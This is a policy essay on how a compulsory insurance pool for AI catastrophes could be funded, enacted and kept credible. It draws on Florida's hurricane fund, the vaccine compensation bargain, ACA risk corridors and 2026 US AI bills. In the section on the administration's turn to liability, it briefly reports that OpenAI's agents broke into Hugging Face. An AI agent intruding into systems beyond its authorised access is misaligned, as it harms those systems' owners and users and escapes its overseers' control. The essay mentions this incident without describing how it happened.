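These changes made insurance cheaper by increasing what the state might owe and reducing what it saved. In 2008 the Hurricane Fund had sold nearly $28 billion of cover but had only $13.1 billion in resources, even with the Berkshire Hathaway deal. By law the fund does not have to pay more than it can raise, so after a very large hurricane, insurers could have received only about half of the reinsurance they had bought. Some small insurers would probably have failed.

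Florida survived its 2007 prices mostly because no hurricane made landfall there for ten years after 2005. The fund's cash grew to $13.8 billion by 2016. Citizens grew to nearly 1.5 million policies in 2012 before the state made a serious effort to move customers back to private insurers. It shrank to about 500,000 policies in 2016, but by June 2024 it insured nearly a quarter of the state's homeowners, according to Boyer and colleagues. Medders and Nicholson advise governments to focus on keeping cover available and insurers solvent, and to resist pressure for prices that are too low.

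Politicians can undermine a reserve by taking its money or by promising more cover than it can fund. Florida's politicians left the money in place but promised far more than it could cover. The same could happen to an AI pool if members persuaded Congress to double the cover without raising contributions. Developers and potential victims would both welcome this until a claim exposed the shortfall. Spain's arrangement is safer in this respect because the Consorcio proposes its rates and the insurance regulator approves them, so legislators don't vote on rates each time they change.

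Adequate prices are also hard to restore once a legislature has lowered them. From 2009 Florida let Citizens raise its rates again, but by no more than 10% a year. Suppose an AI pool first charged E $10 million based on its revenue and later decided to charge the $70 million that matched its risk. Under a 10% limit, E would take 21 years to reach the full price. Few AI companies have existed that long, and E's risk would have changed many times by then.

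### Who should pay early

An AI pool could not simply copy Florida's borrowing either. Lenders trust Florida's bonds because almost everyone in the state who insures a car or a building helps to repay them, and most of those people will still be there after a hurricane. Five developers are a much weaker source of repayment. Payments of $650 million a year would be less than 1% of their combined revenue if it stayed at $100 billion, but they might have no revenue if a catastrophe led the government to shut down the industry. Lenders would therefore probably want a government guarantee.

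The pool therefore has good reason to combine the methods. A reserve of perhaps $1 billion or $2 billion could pay for urgent needs and the first claims. Retrospective premiums from the richest members could cover most of the rest, and the pool could borrow short-term until those members paid. Members would probably resent the yearly contributions less because they would be much smaller than those needed to save $10 billion, and the smaller reserve would leave legislators less money to take.

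The pool most needs advance payment from the members least able to afford it. A's promise to pay $2 billion later is worth nearly $2 billion, as long as its business survives. E's is worth at most half that, and nothing if E caused the catastrophe and went bankrupt. The pool could let each member choose between paying yearly in advance and promising to pay later with a bank's guarantee. A bank would probably charge A little for the guarantee and E a lot, if it would guarantee E's promise at all. E would then have to pay in advance, and it would complain that the rich had found another way to pay less. The pool's best reply would be that A could still be billed $2 billion for a disaster that E caused.

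## Finding a coalition that will enact the pool

A compulsory pool has concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. In the earlier example where some developers have limited assets and contributions depend on revenue, A loses $40 million a year and the average American gains about 16 cents.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why this favours A. If A spent $5 million a year on lobbyists and they defeated the bill, it would still be $35 million better off. Posting a letter in support would cost a citizen more than 16 cents, and the citizen would get the same protection if someone else wrote instead. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later observed that laws with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits do sometimes pass, usually because a politician or campaigner uses a scandal or disaster to get the public's attention.

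### What has overcome such opposition

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986, but without a working tax to finance it or permission to spend from it. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The tax began in January 1990, and the Oil Pollution Act, which let the fund pay for clean-ups and damage, became law that August. No one in either chamber voted against the act on final passage. It helped that legislators had already designed the fund.

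Support can also come from customers whose insurers have left the market, because they are easier to organise than future victims. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism and many insurers began to exclude it. Lenders hesitated to finance large buildings without cover, so property owners, builders and banks joined the insurers in asking for help. In November 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would share the cost of future attacks.

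Insurance exclusions for AI could anger businesses in the same way. But a hospital that loses cover for its AI software wants that cover restored. It has no particular reason to ask for a fund that pays out after a catastrophe caused by a developer's AI, unless its insurer refuses to restore the cover without one.

An industry sometimes wants a scheme because it fears lawsuits. Nuclear companies accepted compulsory insurance in 1957 in return for a limit on their liability, and vaccine makers made a similar bargain in 1986.

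### The vaccine bargain

In the early 1980s many American parents blamed DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, for seizures and brain damage in their children. Scientists later traced many of these cases to other causes, including genetic disorders, but at the time the makers had to defend themselves in court. Families filed nine suits over DTP between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

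Paediatricians feared running out of vaccine. Some of the parents had formed a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together, which wanted compensation and safer vaccines and helped to negotiate the new law. President Reagan had serious reservations about the compensation scheme but signed it in November 1986 as part of a package that included other health measures he wanted.

| Party | What it gained | What it gave up |
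| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine makers | Protection from most lawsuits over side effects | A levy on every dose |
| Injured people | Payment without proving that anyone was careless | The right to sue first, and any payment above $250,000 for pain or for a death |
| Government | A reliable vaccine supply | The work of running the scheme, and the cost of older injuries |
| Buyers of vaccines | A reliable vaccine supply | A slightly higher price |

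A family files its claim against the health secretary rather than the manufacturer, and a court officer called a special master decides it. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family has to prove that it did. The scheme pays for medical care and lost earnings, and usually covers the family's legal costs even if the claim fails. A family can reject the decision and sue the maker, but under much stricter rules than before. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the act bars every claim that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine.

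Congress did not pass the tax until December 1987, so the scheme could not take claims until the following October. At first the tax roughly followed risk, at $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 29 cents for polio. In 1997, after less than ten years of risk pricing, Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine now carries a tax of $2.25.

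By 2025 the scheme had paid out more than $5 billion and still held more than $4 billion. But many cases take years, partly because the law allows only eight special masters. The two $250,000 limits have not changed since 1986, while prices have roughly tripled.

The bargain came under attack in 2025. In July the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, called the scheme broken and promised to fix it. The same month Representative Paul Gosar, a Republican, introduced a bill to let injured people sue vaccine makers directly. Kennedy can change the list of recognised injuries by regulation, after public consultation. If he added a common condition, claims could empty the fund, since 4,000 awards of $1 million each would use up $4 billion.

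In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against influenza and rotavirus. Medical groups challenged the change in court. The compensation scheme is meant for vaccines that the agency recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women, so vaccine makers had reason to wonder whether their protection would last. The makers had accepted the levy decades earlier, and the attack came from people who thought the scheme treated victims unfairly. An AI pool with a liability cap could face the same attack.

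AI developers have less reason to want such a bargain. Lederle faced claims that could have bankrupted it many times over, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost about 1% of its cash and short-term investments. Vaccine makers also had leverage because they could stop selling a product that children needed, whereas some members of Congress would welcome an AI developer's threat to leave the market.

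### What developers say about liability

OpenAI supported a liability limit in Illinois, where Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers from liability for catastrophes such as $1 billion in property damage, or the death or serious injury of 100 people. Developers would have to publish safety plans and would lose the protection if they acted intentionally or recklessly. In a statement in CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it wanted a consistent safety framework across the states. The vaccine makers got their protection in return for a levy, but the Illinois bill, as CBS News describes it, includes no levy on developers.

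OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that deliberate misuse of AI could cause harm on a scale only a government could deal with. He added that the government should not write insurance policies for AI companies, but he did not say who should pay the victims.

Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill that would require independent audits. In October 2026 it confirmed that it was circulating its own draft federal law. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside evaluation. The government could ask a judge to block a model that posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The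 summary mentions no requirement to buy insurance, although Anthropic told investors the same month that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an event.

Both companies have since asked for more regulation. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to halt dangerous models (Eastland, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*). Developers may find safety rules easier to accept than a pool, because they already do some of the testing and wouldn't have to pay for a rival's accident.

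Smaller companies have mostly complained about being held responsible for what others do with their products. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than a hundred young AI companies signed a letter making that argument against California's SB 1047, a safety bill for large models that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's 2026 auditing laws because it expected them to add to a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

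### Insurers and brokers

Insurers want to avoid the risks they can't price while selling cover for the rest. The insurer WR Berkley proposed an exclusion for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. American International Group asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but said it had no plans to use the exclusions immediately.

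AI exclusions are bad for brokers' business. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, told insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step", Hindustan Times reported. Marsh will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excludes AI. A pool that took over only the catastrophic layer might suit both brokers and insurers, since insurers could then sell smaller policies without fearing the largest losses.

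Some of the warnings about uninsured losses come from companies that sell AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the startup where Trout works, estimated in a July 2026 report that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. Others in the industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The company does have a sales motive, but the researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI who co-wrote its report had less obvious reason to exaggerate the damage their employers' products could do.

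### The administration's turn to liability

In March 2026 the White House's legislative framework asked Congress to shield AI developers from some liability by stopping states from penalising them when other people used their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. By July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would check AI models with help from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

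In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was for developers to be liable for what they build. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, not an exemption for harm to the public. Bessent's description better fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill.

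The administration wants to rely mainly on existing laws. Trump has suggested that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, and in October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But courts have few precedents for deciding whether a developer or its customer must pay when an AI agent causes damage (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Until courts settle this, developers can't tell how much a liability limit would be worth to them.

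Some industry officials have asked for a federal backstop, but the administration would probably see that as another way to spare developers from paying for their mistakes. The administration is friendlier to private insurance. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who is now on the task force, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed in September. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could sometimes use the report to refuse to cover the personal liability of the company's executives. That might make executives more careful, but it might also discourage them from writing reports.

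### What the bills would require

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors and report incidents, and would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require developers to buy insurance. Weil, who favours mandatory insurance, says connecting the bill's audits to insurance would require only an amendment.

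Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, who are negotiating a separate bill, have discussed a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In September they had not settled what "reasonable" would mean or how far the government could go in blocking a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Other members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two bills that would create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents.

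| Measure | Main backers | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Senate negotiations | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | A duty of care and government testing |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
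| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Testing, outside evaluation and court orders to block models |
| California's SB 813, now law | McNerney (D) | State approval of expert AI auditors |

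California's law doesn't require insurance, and neither do the other measures in the table as lawyers, reporters and Weil describe them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) doesn't mention insurance among the leading proposals either. So as of December 2026, some researchers like the idea of a compulsory pool, but no leading bill includes one.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one.

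Democrats will still need some Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56. Trump has also suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. It would be easier to write a bill that Trump could describe as making AI companies pay for their own mistakes.

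Republicans are divided. Hawley wants developers to face lawsuits, and Thune has said Congress can guard against the gravest threats without losing the AI race. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed. Some Republicans might prefer a privately run insurer to a new regulator, but others would still see a compulsory contribution as a tax.

### The states and California's SB 813

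States regulate most insurance in the US, so a state could require AI developers to carry insurance before Congress does. Some states already want outsiders to check developers' work. Connecticut's new AI law, for example, sets up a pilot that lets the state approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Newsom signed SB 813, California's version of this idea, on September 9, 2026. A committee had held the bill back in May 2025, but the Senate passed an amended version in January 2026, and the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6 on August 30. The legislature's record, as shown in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), contradicts Weil's statement in late July 2026 that the bill had failed that session.

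The bill lost its protection against lawsuits. The first AI version would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved body had certified their model. An amendment weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later amendments removed it. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires neither an audit nor insurance. If someone sues, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

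The bill became much easier to pass once it no longer forced developers to do anything or gave them a legal shield. A compulsory pool would have to force developers to join and might have to give them a legal shield.

### People who have been harmed

Nobody has yet been hurt in the kind of AI catastrophe a pool would cover, so the future victims of one have no organisation. The closest equivalent is the families who blame chatbots for harm to their children. In September 2025 several parents told a Senate subcommittee that AI companies should have to answer for such harm. One mother said Character.AI had tried to force her case into private arbitration under terms that limited its liability to $100. Families who have been through that will be suspicious of any scheme that takes disputes out of court, even one that pays much more.

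The public is worried too. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. This result could help a politician who wants to regulate AI, but it doesn't show that anyone wants a compensation fund. A group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt frontier development, and its supporters may see a pool as permission to continue.

### The case against a pool

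Bessent's argument for liability also counts against a pool, because insured developers may take less care. The dissenting justices in the 2011 vaccine case similarly complained that nobody would be left to make sure vaccine makers improved their designs. But vaccine makers at least need a federal licence before they can sell a vaccine, and AI developers face no comparable requirement.

Supporters can answer that lawsuits are little threat to a developer that couldn't pay the damages, and that the pool can use deductibles and charge riskier developers more. This is a good answer for E, which has $1 billion in assets. But A could pay for a $10 billion catastrophe, so for A the objection is mostly right unless the pool comes with audits like those in the FRONTIER Act.

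A compulsory pool might also protect large developers from competition. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, $500 million of catastrophe cover would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 6% to 10% of that revenue, but a company with $50 billion at most 0.1%. Bessent has warned separately that large labs could use regulation to stop innovation.

Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Anthropic's plan for federal rules does for companies that earn less than $500 million a year from AI and spend less than $1 billion a year on AI research. But a small company can still build a dangerous model, and if it is exempt, nobody has set money aside for its victims. Weil accepts that insurance might force some companies to slow down or change direction, and he thinks a company should do so if it can't afford to cover the harm it might cause.

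The vaccine scheme shows how victims can lose from such a bargain, through narrower rights to sue and payment limits that inflation erodes. An AI law could raise its limits with inflation and let people reject the pool's offer and sue. But if many sued, developers would get less of the certainty they had paid for. A person with one clear injury and a rich defendant may do better in court, while thousands of people with claims against a bankrupt developer would probably do better with the pool.

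The last objection is that taxpayers will end up paying for whatever the pool can't cover. But without a pool, victims would probably ask Congress for even more. A government backstop is harder to defend, because it commits taxpayers in advance to money that victims would probably request anyway. The government could charge for the backstop up front, though the price would be largely a guess, or recover the money later through a surcharge on AI services.

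### Terms each group might accept

The terms below are inferences from what each group has said and what it stands to lose.

| Group | Terms on which it might accept a pool |
| --- | --- |
| Large developers | A known limit on liability, one set of national rules and a lower charge for good safety work |
| Small and open-weight developers | An exemption below a size or ability threshold, and cover that grows with revenue |
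| Insurers | A fixed limit on what they could owe, and freedom to set prices |
| Brokers | Private insurance for smaller losses, with the pool above it |
| White House | Developers pay, with no legal waiver, no federal money and few new rules |
| Democrats in Congress | Audits and incident reports as well as insurance, and a right to sue |
| Republicans in Congress | A private insurer, a short list of members and no large new agency |
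| States | Freedom to keep stricter laws |
| Victims' groups | Quick payment without proof of fault, limits that rise with inflation and a right to reject the offer |

Most of these terms are compatible, but large developers want a liability limit and the White House has promised not to give them one. Both might accept a limit well above any developer's assets, since victims would lose nothing they could have collected. But developers would gain very little from it for the same reason.

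Developers would gain more from a pool if they were more likely to lose in court. In the earlier example, C loses by joining when victims win only half their cases, but would gain if they won more than three-quarters. A bill like the CLAIM Act could therefore win more support for a pool than a bill proposing one directly. Similarly, the vaccine makers wanted a deal only after the lawsuits had started.

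## Making the promise to continue believable

Under any deal that brings developers into a pool, they pay now in return for promises that later legislators will have to keep. Developers will want a liability limit to hold after a disaster, when voters are angry. Victims will need the money to be there after decades without a claim. Legislators may make these promises sincerely and still give neither group much reason to rely on them.

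### Why a sincere promise can fail

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when a government announces it but stops being the best choice once people have acted on it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977 in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government offers patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. The government then has a reason to cancel the patent, and inventors who foresee this have less reason to start work.

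In years without a catastrophe, legislators would be tempted to spend the pool's reserve or cut contributions, because nobody could yet point to a victim who would go unpaid. After a catastrophe, they would be tempted to charge members more than the promised limit, because they would already have benefited from the members' cooperation and few voters would object.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change. They suggested, for instance, that new rules for economic policy might take effect only two years after Congress passed them. If a vote to abolish an AI pool also took effect only after two years, legislators couldn't use it to fill a gap in this year's budget.

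### When a member would choose to stay

A member that could leave at any time would compare the cost of staying this year with the value of still belonging next year. It would stay if

this year's net cost ≤ β*sV*,

where β is what a dollar next year is worth today, *s* is the chance that the pool survives until then, and *V* is what membership from next year onwards is worth. For members of a compulsory pool, the same comparison shows whether they would want to lobby for abolition.

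In the equal-risk example with charges based on revenue, developer C pays $30 million a year for cover worth $40 million. Suppose it pays in December, when it already knows the year has been quiet, so its net cost is the full $30 million. Membership is worth an average of $10 million a year to C, so *V* is $10 million ÷ (1 − β*s*). The table sets β at 0.95.

| Chance that the pool survives each year | β*sV* for C | What C prefers in a quiet year |
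| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | $158 million | To pay and stay |
| 95% | $93 million | To pay and stay |
| 75% | $25 million | To stop paying |

C stops defending the pool when the pool's yearly chance of survival falls below about 79%. Doubts about the pool's survival can be self-reinforcing, because legislators are more likely to abolish it once C stops defending it.

Developer A pays $40 million a year more than its cover is worth, so its value of *V* is negative. A credible promise to continue the pool can keep members who are satisfied with it, but it wouldn't make A want to stay. If the pool has a 95% chance of surviving each year, future membership costs A the equivalent of about $410 million today. At 99%, it costs about $670 million. A would therefore spend more to stop Congress from creating a durable pool than one likely to be short-lived.

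A bill sent after a loss fails the test by a wide margin. If another developer caused a $10 billion catastrophe and each member owed $2 billion, C would not pay voluntarily, because its future membership would be worth at most $190 million even if it were certain that the pool would last for ever. Spreading the bill over ten years would make it easier to afford but give C no more reason to pay, since it could escape the remaining instalments by leaving. A pool that relies on retrospective premiums therefore needs courts to enforce them, or security it can seize.

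### The chance that the pool ever pays

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a covered loss, roughly the combined risk of the five developers in that example. At the end of each year there is also a 5% chance that Congress abolishes the pool. The chance that the pool survives abolition for twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If *p* is the yearly chance of a loss and *a* is the yearly chance of abolition, the chance that the pool ever pays a loss is

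*p* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)].

| Yearly chance of abolition | Chance of surviving abolition for 20 years | Chance of ever paying a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 5% | 36% | 29% |
| 1% | 82% | 67% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 80% |

If the pool has a 5% chance of being abolished each year, there is a 71% chance that it will be abolished before it has compensated anyone. Cutting that yearly chance to 1% more than doubles the chance that the pool ever pays compensation. These figures assume that the yearly chance of abolition stays constant, although in practice it would probably change as years passed without a loss, and again after a loss.

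If Congress abolished the pool before any claim, members would still have received the cover they paid for. Abolition would do more damage if the pool depended on future contributions to pay for a past loss. In the earlier borrowing example, members repaid $10 billion at 5% interest with payments of $650 million a year for thirty years. If abolition ended those payments, a lender would advance only about $5.9 billion if it faced a 5% chance of abolition each year, or about $8.9 billion if it faced a 1% chance. The law could remove most of this problem by requiring members to keep repaying old debts after the pool closed.

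### When every generation can refuse

The discussion so far has assumed that the terms of membership stay the same from year to year. Lancia, Russo and Worrall (2024), in *Intergenerational Insurance*, ask what terms would be best if people could always refuse to pay. In their model, everyone lives for two periods, first young and then old. In each period, the young and the old start with random amounts of goods that nobody can store. The old never give anything to the young, because they won't live to be repaid. The young may give to the old if they expect the next generation to do the same for them.

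A scheme is sustainable if no generation would do better by refusing to pay and living on what it has. The paper compares this to a scheme that every generation would support in a vote. Suppose a young person starts with a share *e* of the goods and keeps a share *c*. With the paper's measure of wellbeing, the logarithm of consumption, that person will pay if

log *c* − log *e* + β × expected value of [log(1 − *c*′) − log(1 − *e*′)] ≥ 0.

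The first two terms are the cost of paying now, and the rest is the expected gain in old age. Here *e*′ is what the next generation starts with, and *c*′ is what it keeps.

Some invented numbers show why the young might refuse to contribute to such a scheme. Suppose the young start with either 40 or 80 units out of 100, with equal probability, and β is 0.9. A planner would like young people who start with 80 to hand over 30, so that young and old have 50 each. The young lose 0.47 in the formula's units by having 50 instead of 80. In return, they have an even chance that the next generation will also start with 80, which would leave them with 50 instead of 20 in old age. That chance is worth only 0.41 to them, so they refuse.

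The planner could offer them more in old age. They would hand over the full 30 now for a promise of 57 later, payable if the next generation is also rich. But that generation would have to hand over 37 and would want a promise of 79. The one after that would have to hand over 59 and would want a promise of more than the 100 units that exist.

The best sustainable scheme avoids this by requiring a little less today and promising a little more later. What one generation pays then depends on what the previous one was promised, and therefore on past shocks, even though the odds are the same in every period. The effect of a shock eventually ends. In the example, a generation that starts with 40 hands over nothing and has no reason to refuse, so the promise falls back to its basic level and earlier events stop mattering. Lancia and colleagues call this resetting. They also show that history matters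 in the long run only if there is both risk and freedom to refuse. If someone could force the young to pay, the best transfer would depend only on what the young and old had at the time.

This suggests that members of an AI pool who have just paid an unusually large bill may need something in return, such as lower contributions for several years. The concession should be temporary, or the pool would owe more after each bill. A pool that could reliably enforce payment could use the same formula every year, without these adjustments. The comparison with generations is loose because most developers, unlike the young in the model, will never collect, which makes enforcement even more necessary for the pool.

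### Ways to make breaking the promise harder

One Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing an ordinary law. It can only make repeal slower, more expensive or more embarrassing, and most ways of doing so also make the scheme harder to update.

| Device | What it protects against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long term | Lapses through neglect and frequent fights over renewal | Outdated thresholds and limits may stay in force |
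| Sunset clause | A scheme that outlives its purpose | Certainty, because opponents can win by doing nothing |
| Earmarked trust fund | Legislators who spend contributions on something else | Freedom to use the money for a new kind of harm |
| Contract with each member | Changes to terms that members have already paid for | The government may owe damages if it updates the terms |
| Independent board | Popular but inadequate prices | Voters and legislators have less say |
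| Claims enforceable in court | Refusal to pay after a loss | Payments are hard to reduce if losses are far larger than expected |

A long term keeps the pool from lapsing if Congress fails to act, but Congress could still vote to abolish it. A pool with a 90% chance of renewal every seven years would face about the same risk of lapsing as one with a 98.5% chance every year. The nuclear liability law now runs for forty years, which suits reactors but is far longer than OpenAI, founded in 2015, has existed. A forty-year AI law would need thresholds and limits that someone could revise without renegotiating the whole law.

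A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, suits a fast-changing technology better because it forces them to review the scheme. It also gives opponents an advantage, and Congress may renew the scheme for only a few months at a time, as it often has with federal flood insurance. Whether A would want renewal depends on which parts of the scheme expire. A might welcome a lapse if contributions and the liability limit ended together, but it would have a strong reason to lobby for renewal if only the limit ended and members still had to contribute.

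Earmarking can keep contributions separate from other spending, but it can't guarantee that they will be enough. US Social Security has had trust funds for decades, yet by law it must cut payments if its retirement fund runs out. The fund is on course to run out in late 2032 and would then cover only about 78% of scheduled benefits, according to Colorado Politics' *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to save Social Security* (2026). Congress has put off dealing with the shortfall for years, even though tens of millions of people rely on those benefits. It could act with even less urgency for the future victims of an AI catastrophe.

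In July 2026 a group of senators proposed that an advisory board draft a bill to keep Social Security solvent for at least fifty years, and that Congress be required to vote on a bill after no more than 100 hours of debate. Passage would still take three-fifths of the Senate, so the vote might not produce a law. Even starting such a process is difficult. An attempt in 2024 to create a debt commission collapsed after the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform lobbied against it, according to AP's *Bipartisan group of senators introduces legislation to avert looming Social Security shortfall* (2026).

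An AI pool's board could have more power than that. The law could let it set contributions within a range and revise the list of members each year, with its decisions taking effect unless Congress voted to block them. But a board of federal officials may not stay independent. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal labour boards while their cases continued, although the law said he could dismiss them only for cause. The president would have less influence over the board of a private mutual, but AI developers would have more.

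The US nuclear waste program combined contracts with an earmarked fund, but the government still didn't keep its promise. Under a 1982 law, nuclear operators paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a federal Nuclear Waste Fund, and the government signed contracts to start taking their used fuel by January 1998. It never opened a site for the fuel, which is still at their plants. The operators sued under the contracts, and the government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages and settlements. It stopped charging the fee in 2014 after a court ruling, but the fund still holds more than $40 billion.

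An AI pool might have no one both able and willing to defend its reserve in court. If Congress emptied the reserve in a quiet year, there would be no victims yet to sue. The members could sue, but they might welcome the drop in their contributions. Lawmakers could address this by appointing a trustee for future victims, or by letting state attorneys general sue before any catastrophe happened.

These devices would do least harm if they protected only part of the scheme. Congress could make the rules for using the reserve and paying existing claims hard to change, while letting a board continue to revise the membership threshold, the safety discounts and the definition of a catastrophe. Members would then know how the money they had already paid could be used, even if they did not know exactly what they would pay in ten years.

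### The risk corridors of the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new markets for individual health insurance, which opened in 2014. Insurers had to accept people who were already ill, and they had no records to estimate those people's costs from. To keep insurers from charging high prices or staying out of the markets, Congress offered to share their gains and losses for three years through a scheme called risk corridors.

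Each insurer had a target for its costs, based on its premiums. If its costs came within 3% of the target, neither the insurer nor the government paid the other. If they were higher, the government paid half of the costs between 103% and 108% of the target and 80% of any costs above that. An insurer with a $100 million target and $112 million in costs would receive $5.7 million. Insurers with unexpectedly low costs paid the government under a matching formula.

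The law said that the government "shall pay" these sums, but it set aside no money for them and did not say what would happen if too few insurers had gains to share. Republicans, including Senator Marco Rubio, attacked the scheme as a bailout of insurers. In December 2014 Congress barred the health department from using its main sources of money to cover a shortfall, and it repeated the ban in the next two years' spending laws. By the time of the first ban, insurers had sold a year of policies at prices that assumed the government would share their losses. Congress already had the low prices it wanted and could save money by not paying what the government had promised.

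For 2014, insurers were due about $2.87 billion, but those with gains had paid in only $362 million. In October 2015 the government announced it would pay 12.6 cents on the dollar.

Some insurers could not wait for the rest. Kentucky Health Cooperative, a non-profit insurer with about 51,000 members, had expected $77 million. Within days of learning that it would get $9.7 million, it announced that it would close. In Illinois, regulators shut down Land of Lincoln Health in 2016, and about 49,000 people lost their cover at the end of September. Oregon's regulators put Moda Health, which was owed more than $200 million, under supervision until it could raise money elsewhere.

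By January 2016, 12 of the 23 non-profit co-operatives that had opened under the act had stopped operating. The missing payments contributed, but many of these insurers also had little capital and had set their prices too low, so some might have failed anyway. They were also the insurers that most needed the government to pay on time, since large insurers could absorb the loss or leave the markets.

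Moda and others sued. Lower courts disagreed, and in 2018 a federal appeals court sided with the government. In April 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the insurers in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States*. The Court held that "shall pay" had created a debt, and that Congress had not cancelled the debt by refusing to fund it. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought Congress had never given the insurers a right to sue for the money. More than $12 billion was at stake, and the government paid it from a permanent fund for court judgments. Federal law does not normally allow interest on such claims, so insurers that had waited more than four years generally got only the original amount.

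The insurers' victory makes it riskier for Congress to break such a plainly worded promise. But the ruling did not reopen Kentucky Health Cooperative, and the legislators who voted for the ban had already received credit for stopping a bailout. People harmed in an AI catastrophe would be even less able to wait for payment, because many would have medical bills and no income. The law would have to authorise payments permanently, so that releasing them required no new vote. It could also require interest on late payments to discourage delay.

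### How the terrorism programme divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, shows how a promise can last when it comes up for renewal every few years. According to InsureReinsure, commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but their customers don't have to buy it. The federal government would pay part of the cost of a large attack, though it has never had to.

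The government pays only if the treasury secretary certifies an attack as an act of terrorism. The attack must cause more than $5 million of insured losses, and the industry's total losses must exceed $200 million, according to Carrier Management. Each insurer then pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of policy the act covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, and the insurer pays the rest. Once total losses in a year reach $100 billion, neither has to pay any more.

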